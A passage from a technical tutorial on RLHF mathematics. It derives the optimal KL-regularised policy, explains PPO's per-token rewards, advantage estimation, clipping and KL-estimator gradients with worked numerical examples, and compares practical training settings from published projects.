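The best policy under the standard objective has an exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in an appendix to the DPO paper, but the result is older, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) traces it back to work from 2010. The derivation rewrites J until only one part of it depends on the policy. Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under the same sum:

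J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) [log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]

Now r(x,y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x,y)/β), and subtracting a logarithm is the same as dividing inside one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

This sum would be a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) were probabilities, but they do not add up to 1. Their total is a number called the partition function:

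Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over all answers y

Dividing each term by the total turns them into a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The last step replaces π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) with Z(x) π*(y|x). Since the policy's probabilities add up to 1, log Z(x) comes out of the sum, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so J reaches its maximum, β log Z(x), when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which means π equals π*.

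The divergence in the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, where training starts, while KL(π‖π*) measures how far it still is from π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity and calls π* the "exponential tilt" of the reference policy. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayesian inference, in which the reference policy is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence and π* is the updated belief.

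Adding the same amount to every answer's reward multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, so π* stays the same. It therefore doesn't matter that comparisons can't determine the overall level of the rewards. The scale does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's answers.

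### How β changes the best policy

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by e², e and 1. The products are 1.478, 1.359 and 0.3, which add up to Z = 3.137. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. The maximum of J is log 3.137, or 1.143, so the policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which scored 1.141, was already very close to the maximum. The next table repeats the calculation for a higher and a lower β.

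| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| π* at β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.23 |
| π* at β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.72 |

At β = 2, the best policy still gives B more often than A, although people prefer A 73% of the time. This is the exact optimum with perfectly accurate scores, so the cause is not a training error. The reference policy gave B 2.5 times as often as A, and at β = 2 a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of A by only e^0.5, or 1.65. GX-Chen and colleagues show that any two answers tie when the difference in reward equals β times the difference in reference log-probability. For A and B, this happens at β = 1/0.916, or about 1.09.

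Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how often real models, if perfectly trained, would give the preferred answer the higher probability. They used a dataset in which several people had judged each pair. For Google's Gemma 7B, the figure was between 67% and 100%, depending on β. They don't recommend it as a measure of quality, and a policy can improve a lot without reversing a ranking. In the example, β = 2 cuts the wrong answer's probability from 30% to 18%.

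Anthropic researchers found that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. The example in the table shows a similar pattern. The average score rises by 0.25, 0.48 and 0.81 at the three settings, and the square roots of the divergences are 0.25, 0.48 and 0.85. The numbers nearly match only because of the scores in this example, but the proportionality holds for any rewards as long as π* stays close to the reference policy. The objective may therefore explain part of the pattern, although a real training run does not pass through a series of exact optima.

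Very low values of β make π* extremely narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward lead of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely answers about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer that the reference policy can give keeps some probability. That premise is mathematically true, but it does not rule out collapse in practice when the probability is this small.

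Lowering β makes a rare answer more probable relative to a common one only if the rare answer has the higher reward. If A and B had the same reward, B would remain 2.5 times as probable as A at every β. Such ties are usual in training on mathematics, where every correct solution earns the same reward.

Researchers disagree about whether the reverse KL is to blame for this loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the reverse KL's tendency to concentrate a policy on one group of good answers at the expense of others. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that this tendency appears when a policy is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit a target with two peaks. They argue that a flexible policy can match the target under either direction of the KL, so if π* is narrow, a perfectly trained policy will be narrow too. This follows from the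 formula for π*, but it doesn't establish how much more variety is lost when training stops short of the optimum, as it does in practice.

### Why the formula is not enough

Z takes a few seconds to work out with three answers. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹³ answers, too many for any computer to score. Most chatbot answers are far longer.

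Z is also the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over answers drawn from the reference policy, so developers could try to estimate it from a sample, but a few rare answers can dominate the average. Each answer's share of Z equals its probability under π*, so at β = 0.5, A contributes 73% of Z but makes up only 20% of the reference policy's answers. In a real model, the answers that contribute most might appear once in a million samples. Ziegler and colleagues used sampling to estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence for a small model with a known reward, and judged PPO against that estimate. However, an estimate of Z doesn't produce a model that writes answers according to π*. A developer who wants such answers would have to draw many reference answers for every user's question and select among them by reward, or train a network to imitate π*.

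Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. It works for supervised fine-tuning because the demonstration is fixed text, and its probability changes smoothly with the parameters. In RLHF, backpropagation can't trace the reward back to the parameters, because the policy generates the answer by sampling tokens at random. If the probability of a token rises from 0.50 to 0.51, sampling usually gives the same token as before and occasionally a completely different one, so the reward for the sampled answer doesn't change smoothly with the parameters.

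Rafailov and colleagues slightly overstate this when they say that the objective is not differentiable. In the three-answer example, the average reward is 2π(A|x) + π(B|x), which changes smoothly with the probabilities. Backpropagation would work if a program could sum over every answer. It fails only when the program has to use a sample instead of the full sum.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show how easily this goes wrong even for the KL term. If a program samples answers, puts log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) straight into the loss and differentiates it, the penalty has no systematic effect at any value of β. Its gradient is zero on average, because probabilities add up to 1 and a rise in some means an equal fall in others. When Shah and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics this way, training became unstable for five of the eight combinations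 of model and β. Subtracting the same quantity from the reward gave the correct gradient on average and stable training.

### Sampling or rearranging

PPO keeps the objective and moves towards π* by trial and error. It samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes tokens more probable if they did better than expected after the KL penalty. Because β log Z(x) is the same for every policy, any change that raises J also brings the policy closer to π*, and PPO never has to calculate Z. PPO may still not reach π*. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference policy. A given reward and β allow only one divergence at the exact optimum, so at least some of those runs had not reached it.

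DPO starts from the formula for π* and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two answers' rewards. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the preference pairs with ordinary backpropagation, because the answers in those pairs are fixed text. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO can lead to a different policy from PPO's when the network cannot represent π* exactly.

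## How PPO updates the language model

PPO improves the policy in rounds. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the other networks turn every answer into rewards for its tokens, and a few gradient steps make the tokens that did better than expected more probable. PPO then discards the answers and starts again with the updated policy.

### One iteration in order

PPO needs four networks. It trains the policy and the value model, while the reference policy and the reward model stay frozen. The value model takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's value model as a copy of the reward model.

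In the pseudocode below, T is the number of tokens in an answer, and π_old is the policy that generated the answers. The function clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) returns ρ if it lies between the two limits, and the nearer limit otherwise.

```
start the policy from the SFT model
start the value model from the reward model

repeat:
    π_old ← copy of the current policy

    for each prompt x in the batch:
        sample an answer y with tokens 1 … T from π_old
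        for each token t:
            R[t] ← −β × (log π_old(token t) − log π_ref(token t))
            V[t] ← value model's prediction just before token t
        R[T] ← R[T] + r(x, y)              # reward-model score

        V[T+1] ← 0;  A[T+1] ← 0
        for t = T down to 1:
            δ    ← R[t] + V[t+1] − V[t]
            A[t] ← δ + λ × A[t+1]          # advantage
            G[t] ← A[t] + V[t]             # target for value model

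    for each pass over the batch, for each minibatch:
        ρ[t] ← π(token t) / π_old(token t)
        step the policy to increase the average of
            min(ρ[t] × A[t], clip(ρ[t], 1−ε, 1+ε) × A[t])
        step the value model to reduce the average of
            (its new prediction − G[t])²
```

InstructGPT's training split each batch of 512 answers into eight minibatches of 64 and made one pass through them. Each run used 256,000 answers, or 500 iterations and 4,000 gradient steps. There were about 31,000 prompts, so the policy answered each one roughly eight times. Huang and colleagues also used batches of 512, but they made four passes through each batch without splitting it and trained on a million answers in total.

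### Rewards for individual tokens

The reward model scores complete answers, but the policy generates one token at a time. PPO adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward. The KL penalty can be split among the tokens because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each token's penalty is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy.

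Take a three-token answer that the reward model scores at 1.5, with β = 0.05.

| Token | log(π/π_ref) | KL term | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.02 | | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.04 | | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.2 | +0.01 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| Total | 1.0 | −0.05 | 1.5 | 1.45 |

The second token has 2.2 times its reference probability under the policy, so it receives a penalty of 0.04. The third token is less probable under the policy than under the reference policy, so it receives a small bonus. A whole answer can also receive a bonus, but the average penalty over many answers from the policy cannot be negative, because it is β times the KL divergence. The total reward, averaged in the same way, is the objective J from the previous section.

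### Why raising log-probabilities works

Backpropagation cannot trace a reward back through randomly sampled tokens. The policy gradient gets around this by rewriting the gradient of the average reward as an average that a program can estimate from samples. For fixed rewards, only the probabilities change with the policy's parameters:

∇ Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) = Σ r(x,y) ∇π(y|x)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π(y|x) equals π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x), and therefore

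∇ Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers. A program can sample an answer, compute the gradient of its log-probability by ordinary backpropagation, and multiply that gradient by the reward. This is the supervised fine-tuning gradient weighted by the reward, so the policy learns to imitate its own answers, especially the high-scoring ones.

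The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. In the three-answer example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number per answer, called a logit. It computes the probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Raising A's logit by a small amount raises log π(A) by 0.8 times that amount and lowers log π(B) and log π(C) by 0.2 times that amount each. The table gives the estimated gradient for A's logit from one sampled answer, using three different weights.

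| Weight | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | If C is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| True score plus 10 | 9.60 | −2.20 | −2.00 | 0.22 | 4.69 |
| True score minus 0.9 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

All three weights give the right average, 0.22. But when every score is 10 higher, each update strongly reinforces whichever answer was sampled, including the wrong answer C, and the updates average out to the right direction only over many samples. Subtracting the average score of 0.9 makes the estimate much steadier. The middle row needs about 190 times as many samples as the bottom row to reach the same precision. This matters in RLHF because the reward model is trained on comparisons, which don't determine the overall level of its scores.

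The number subtracted is called a baseline, b. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged because it contributes b Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b ∇Σ π(y|x), which is zero since the probabilities add up to 1. This remains true if the baseline varies between prompts or tokens, as long as it does not depend on the token being judged.

Long answers are another source of noise. If one score rewards all 200 tokens of an answer equally, a mistake in one place lowers the reward for well-chosen tokens elsewhere. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) describe this as the effect of an action being confounded with the effects of past and future actions, and note that the variance grows with the length of the task. Dropping the rewards that came before a token removes some of this noise, since the token cannot have affected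 them. The rest of the improvement comes from a better baseline.

### What the value model adds

The value model supplies a separate baseline for every token. A token's advantage is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward before. If the value model predicts 0.8 before a token and 1.0 after it, the token's estimated advantage is 0.2. The advantage is positive for tokens that are better than the policy's average choice at that point and negative for worse ones. Schulman and colleagues wrote in a 2015 paper that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

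Nobody knows the true advantage, so PPO has to estimate it. The simplest estimate, δ, looks one token ahead:

δₜ = Rₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

Suppose the value model predicts 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 before tokens 1, 2 and 3 of the three-token answer. No reward remains after the last token, so the value there is zero.

- δ₁ = −0.02 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.18
- δ₂ = −0.04 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.16
- δ₃ = 1.51 + 0 − 1.2 = 0.31

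This estimate varies little from sample to sample, but it depends heavily on the value model. For the first token, δ₁ doesn't include the score that the answer later received. The opposite extreme is to add up all the rewards that followed and subtract the starting value, which gives 1.45 − 0.8 = 0.65. That estimate keeps the policy gradient correct on average no matter how poor the value model is, but it includes all the randomness of the remaining tokens.

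Generalised advantage estimation mixes the two extremes and everything in between. For the first token, looking one, two and three tokens ahead gives estimates of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.65. With λ = 0.95, the method gives these estimates weights of 5%, 4.75% and 90.25%, and the result is 0.61. The weighted average simplifies to a sum:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A program can compute the advantages backwards from the end of the answer. The third token's advantage is 0.31, the second's is 0.16 + 0.95 × 0.31 = 0.45, and the first's is 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.61.

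| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

All three advantages are positive because the answer scored better than the value model predicted. Adding each advantage to the old prediction gives the value model new training targets of 1.41, 1.45 and 1.51. Training on these targets raises its predictions for similar answers, so the next answer of this quality will have a smaller advantage. Huang and colleagues observe that a trained value model acts like a reward model that scores every token.

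The effect of a value of 0.95 compounds with each token. Huang and colleagues used this value for summaries of up to 53 tokens. At that length, a surprise at the last token reaches the first token at only 0.95⁵², or 7%, of its size. Over a distance of 100 tokens, it shrinks to 0.6%. The training signal for the early tokens of a long answer therefore comes mostly from changes in the value model's predictions, so mistakes in those predictions matter more. Schulman and colleagues (2015) regard bias from such mistakes as more harmful than variance, because more samples reduce variance, while a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

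Their method has a second parameter, the discount γ, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.99, a token 200 places before the end would receive 13% of the final score. The 2015 paper treats γ as another way to reduce variance, but a discount biases the gradient even when the value model is perfect, whereas λ does so only when the value model is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount, so InstructGPT's final score counted in full for every token.

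### The probability ratio and the clipped objective

Sampling answers is slow, so developers want several gradient steps from each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

If a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 since sampling, the old batch contains too few examples of it, so each example is weighted by ρ = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Before the first step, every ratio is 1, so the gradient of ρA is A∇log π, the ordinary policy gradient. The correction is incomplete because it accounts for changes in the token's probability but not for changes in how often the policy writes the preceding text.

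Maximising ρA without a limit would be dangerous. The estimate of A came from the old policy's behaviour, and it says little about a policy that has changed a great deal. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, report that repeated steps on the same data often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, set a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, but it was complicated to implement. PPO replaces the limit with a change to the objective:

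L = average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A)

InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, which sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. The second token in the example has an advantage of 0.45. The table shows the objective for that token, and for one with an advantage of −0.45, at ratios of 1.3 and 0.7.

| Advantage | Ratio | ρA | Clipped ratio × A | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.45 | 1.3 | 0.585 | 0.540 | 0.540 | None |
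| +0.45 | 0.7 | 0.315 | 0.360 | 0.315 | Raises the probability |
| −0.45 | 1.3 | −0.585 | −0.540 | −0.585 | Lowers the probability |
| −0.45 | 0.7 | −0.315 | −0.360 | −0.360 | None |

In the top row, the good token is already 30% more probable than when the policy sampled it. The minimum is 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54, and it stays at 0.54 if the ratio rises slightly, so the token contributes no gradient. In the bottom row, the bad token is already 30% less probable, and it contributes no gradient either.

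In the middle rows, the probability has moved the wrong way. This can happen because all tokens share the same network, so a step that helps one token may hurt another. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, which still changes with ρ, so the gradient pushes the probability back. Clipping without the minimum would leave a bad token at a ratio of 1.3 with no gradient to correct it.

Clipping does not strictly limit the ratio. It has no effect on the first step, when every ratio is 1, and that step may already push some ratios past 1.2. A token whose ratio is beyond the limit then contributes no gradient, so clipping doesn't pull the ratio back, and updates for other tokens can push it further. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Wang and colleagues that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence.

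The ratio is also a crude measure of change. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio exceeds the limit even though only 0.1% of the total probability has moved, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.73 stays within the limit despite moving 17%. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes clipping as a limit on a noisy, single-token estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved, and argues that this works badly with the large vocabularies of language models, where most tokens are rare.

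### The evidence for clipping

The original evidence came from seven simulated robotics tasks, on which Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective in 2017. They ran each version three times per task, using policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy averaged at most 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39.

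The negative score came from one task, a running robot called half cheetah, where the policy became much worse than random. Unrestrained updates can therefore fail badly, but the average makes them look worse than they were on a typical task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* also cites a 2020 finding by Engstrom and colleagues that implementation details matter more than clipping.

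PPO uses the importance ratio both to correct for old samples and to decide when to clip. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed each use separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle with GRPO, a relative of PPO that uses the same clipped objective but has no value model, and took two gradient steps per batch. Training became unstable when they removed clipping, but removing the correction made little difference.

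They then took one step per batch, so every answer came from the current policy. In theory this gives the cleanest policy gradient, but the ratio is always 1, so clipping has no effect. The policy improved at first, then drifted far from the reference policy and collapsed within 800 steps. Old samples cannot have caused this, which suggests the steps themselves needed some limit.

Training without clipping stayed stable with Dr. GRPO, a variant that takes smaller steps, for the 300 steps that Zhang and colleagues tested. Unlike classic RLHF, their main runs had no KL penalty and used exact answer checks instead of a learned reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that a language model can need a limit on its updates, but not that PPO with a value model and a KL penalty would collapse in the same way.

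### Two different restraints

Clipping and the KL penalty in RLHF are easy to confuse, partly because the 2017 paper tested a KL penalty as a substitute for clipping. That penalty measured how far the policy had moved from the old policy, which generated the current batch. The penalty in RLHF measures the distance from the reference policy, which stays fixed throughout training.

Clipping discourages large changes within one iteration, but the limit resets at the start of the next. If a token's probability rises by 20% in every iteration, it never exceeds the limit, but after ten iterations it is 6.2 times as high, having risen from 0.1 to 0.62, for example. InstructGPT's training had 500 iterations, so clipping alone would have allowed almost any amount of drift.

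The KL penalty does account for the policy's accumulated drift from the reference model. At β = 0.05, if a token has 6.2 times its reference probability, the penalty subtracts 0.09 from the reward each time the policy uses it. But PPO calculates the penalty when it samples the answer and keeps it fixed during the gradient steps that follow, so if one of those steps changes the policy too much, the penalty reflects this only in the next batch.

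The KL penalty discourages divergence but doesn't cap it. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy and β = 0.05, divergence reached about 50 and 85. The penalty therefore subtracted around 2.5 and 4.3 points per summary, but the reward model's scores had risen by enough to outweigh it.

In practice, clipping and the KL penalty can each partly substitute for the other. When Zhang and colleagues trained with an objective that had neither a ratio nor clipping, a sufficiently strong KL penalty prevented collapse. A small KL penalty did not prevent collapse in GRPO with one step per batch.

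### Estimating the KL term

The charge in PPO, log(π/π_ref) for the sampled token, is one of three common estimates of the KL divergence. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, described the other two in a blog post. With ℓ standing for log(π/π_ref), they are

- K1 = ℓ
- K2 = ℓ²/2
- K3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The next table applies them to the policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which has a true divergence of 0.26.

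| Estimate | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.92 | −0.22 | −1.10 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| K2 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| K3 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

K1 is correct on average, but its individual values vary widely and can be negative, although a divergence never is. K2 varies less but is slightly wrong on average. K3 is correct on average and varies little, because its extra term e^(−ℓ) − 1 averages zero and tends to cancel the noise in ℓ. K3 looks like the best choice for reporting the size of the divergence.

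K3 is prone to rounding error when the policy is almost identical to the reference policy, as it is at the start of training. If ℓ is 0.0001, K3 should be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding e^(−ℓ) can introduce an error several times larger than the answer. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, found related rounding problems in all three estimates and suggests computing K3 from a series that avoids subtracting nearly equal numbers. Amos doesn't examine how these errors affect training, and notes that the gradient from the reward may dominate at the start of training anyway.

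### Differentiating the KL term

A good estimate of the KL divergence does not necessarily give a good gradient. Changing the policy affects the average KL penalty by changing both the penalty on each answer and how often each answer occurs. Putting the estimate in the loss and differentiating it captures only the change in the penalties, while subtracting it from the reward, as PPO does, captures only the change in how often answers occur.

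For K1, the change in the penalties averages zero, so the other part of the expression gives the whole gradient. This is why PPO's method is correct and why putting K1 in the loss has no systematic effect. According to *EMA Policy Gradient*, K2 has the wrong value but gives the correct gradient when differentiated in the loss. Differentiating K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL.

In the three-answer example, the policy gives A a higher probability than the reference model does, and gives B and C lower ones, so a correct penalty should lower A's logit and raise the other two. The table shows the average push on each logit before multiplying by β.

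| Estimate and placement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss | −0.33 | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.03 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the probability of C in the wrong direction. The policy already gives C only a third of its reference probability, but K3 is always positive and is largest for C, so it penalises the policy most for producing C. K1 is negative for C, so it gives the policy a bonus for producing it.

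Shah and colleagues found a matching pattern when they trained Qwen and Llama models with RLOO instead of PPO. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. K3 in the loss and K1 in the reward were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better final models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama it was 16% and 4%, so the larger gain was not always on unfamiliar tasks.

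These results matter because K3 is often used in the loss. GRPO popularised it, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found similar problems in open-source RLHF projects. They consider it a bug because the penalty works only by accident. In an experiment with 100 possible answers, the policy approached the optimum for the forward KL instead of π*.

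Some developers knowingly accept the difference. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions from retrieved documents, uses K3 in the loss and omits the other part of the gradient because of its high variance. The paper acknowledges that this modifies the objective.

How much this matters seems to depend on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same divergence. The two directions of the KL are nearly equal when the policies are close. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two policies starting much further apart. K3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the choice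 can matter in ordinary training too, but they measured accuracy on test questions rather than reward at a given divergence, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

Even with K2, a loss that treats each token separately also ignores how a token affects which tokens come later, and therefore their KL penalties. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos reduced the divergence faster when they included these later penalties. PPO includes them through the advantage. In the three-token example, the first token's advantage of 0.61 accounts for the penalty of 0.04 on the second.

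PPO's KL gradient is unbiased only while the answers come from the current policy and the advantages are accurate. After the first gradient step, the answers are slightly out of date. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that K2's gradient also becomes biased then, though usually less than those of K1 and K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues tested answers from policies several updates old. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty, and K1 in the reward again produced the more accurate model.

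## Running PPO in practice, and methods that drop its value model

Running PPO requires keeping four large networks available and generating new text in every iteration. Small choices in the code can determine whether a run improves the policy or ruins it. These difficulties have led researchers to ask which parts of PPO are needed to train a language model, and several newer methods leave out the value model, clipping or both.

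### The cost of four networks and fresh text

Training a network takes much more memory than running it. Ouyang and colleagues used 16-bit weights with a 32-bit master copy, and the Adam optimiser, which stores two running averages for every parameter. With 16-bit gradients, that comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 bytes for a frozen network. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the trained policy and value model need about 112 GB each, and the frozen reference policy and reward model need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, not counting the intermediate results that backpropagation stores.

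Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on machines with eight 80 GB processors each. Huang and colleagues also used eight-processor machines and split the optimiser's data across the processors. For their 6.9-billion-parameter runs, they still had to move the reference policy and the reward model into the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower.

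Two common ways to save memory are to use smaller value and reward models and to share one network between models. InstructGPT used value and reward models of 6 billion parameters each with its 175-billion-parameter policy, so the four networks had 362 billion parameters in total instead of 700 billion. In preliminary experiments, reward models of this size had led to policies as strong as those trained with larger reward models. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, loaded the SFT model only once and represented the policy, value model and reward model as adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the shared network.

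Generating answers adds to PPO's training time. The reward model can process a finished answer in one pass, but the policy has to generate it one token at a time, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 sequential steps. InstructGPT's largest PPO run used about twelve times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, which took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy.

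### Choices that decide whether a run works

Developers normally switch off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time. If the probability is 0.20 when sampling and 0.25 a moment later, the ratio is 1.25, which exceeds PPO's upper limit of 1.2 even though the policy hasn't been trained in between. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason.

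Starting the value model as a copy of the reward model gives it some information about what makes an answer good. Huang and colleagues say this improves the first updates to the policy and reduces its drift. But the copy also has the reward model's invalid scores for unfinished answers. For the summary with −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last, the value model's initial estimate at the first token would be about 5.5 too low, so any opening token would look far better than expected.

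Zheng and colleagues found that value models initialised from the reward model and from the SFT model gave similar results. Training the value model alone before PPO began made the run more stable, because the policy then received sensible advantage estimates from the first update. Starting the policy from the SFT model mattered much more, because PPO severely damaged the ability of a pretrained model without SFT to produce language.

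Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to answers without an end-of-text token, which encourages the policy to finish within the 53-token limit. This works only if most finished answers score above −1. One of their reward models gave an ordinary SFT summary −3.4, so under that model an unfinished answer would score higher than such a summary. The penalty therefore has to suit the reward model. A related mistake is to use the end-of-text token as padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. Training code usually ignores padding, so the model would never learn to stop.

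Whitening rescales numbers by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The three-token answer in the previous section had advantages of 0.61, 0.45 and 0.31. If it were the only answer in the batch, whitening would turn them into 1.25, −0.05 and −1.20. In a real batch, the average covers many answers, so whitening compares each token's advantage with those of all the other tokens in the batch. It keeps update sizes steady when the scale of the rewards changes, and it removes errors that the value model makes equally on every token.

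Kutalev and Markoff found that whitening the advantages kept PPO stable, whereas their runs often diverged suddenly when they normalised the rewards with a moving average and standard deviation. But once the policy stops improving, the remaining advantages are mostly noise, and whitening scales them up to the usual size. The updates then gradually damage the policy unless developers stop the run or lower the learning rate.

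Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, recommend normalising the rewards and clipping extreme values, and they found the KL penalty critical for long, stable runs. Their recipe combined several safeguards, which may explain why reward normalisation worked for them. Huang and colleagues tested a milder version that rescales the rewards without shifting their average. It produced shorter summaries that won comparisons less often, but summaries of equal length were about as good with or without it.

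The three projects ran PPO with fairly different settings.

| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled per batch | 512 | 512 | 128 |
| Answers per gradient step | 64 | 512 | 32 |
| Value model's learning rate | 5 to 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all three stages and every model size, without tuning it. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. However, two runs with the smallest model collapsed. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, and longer summaries won more often, but PPO also beat SFT among summaries of similar length.

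### Lost abilities and the pretraining mix

PPO can make a model worse at tasks outside its training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on public benchmarks, including SQuADv2, DROP and HellaSwag. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. The table shows the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

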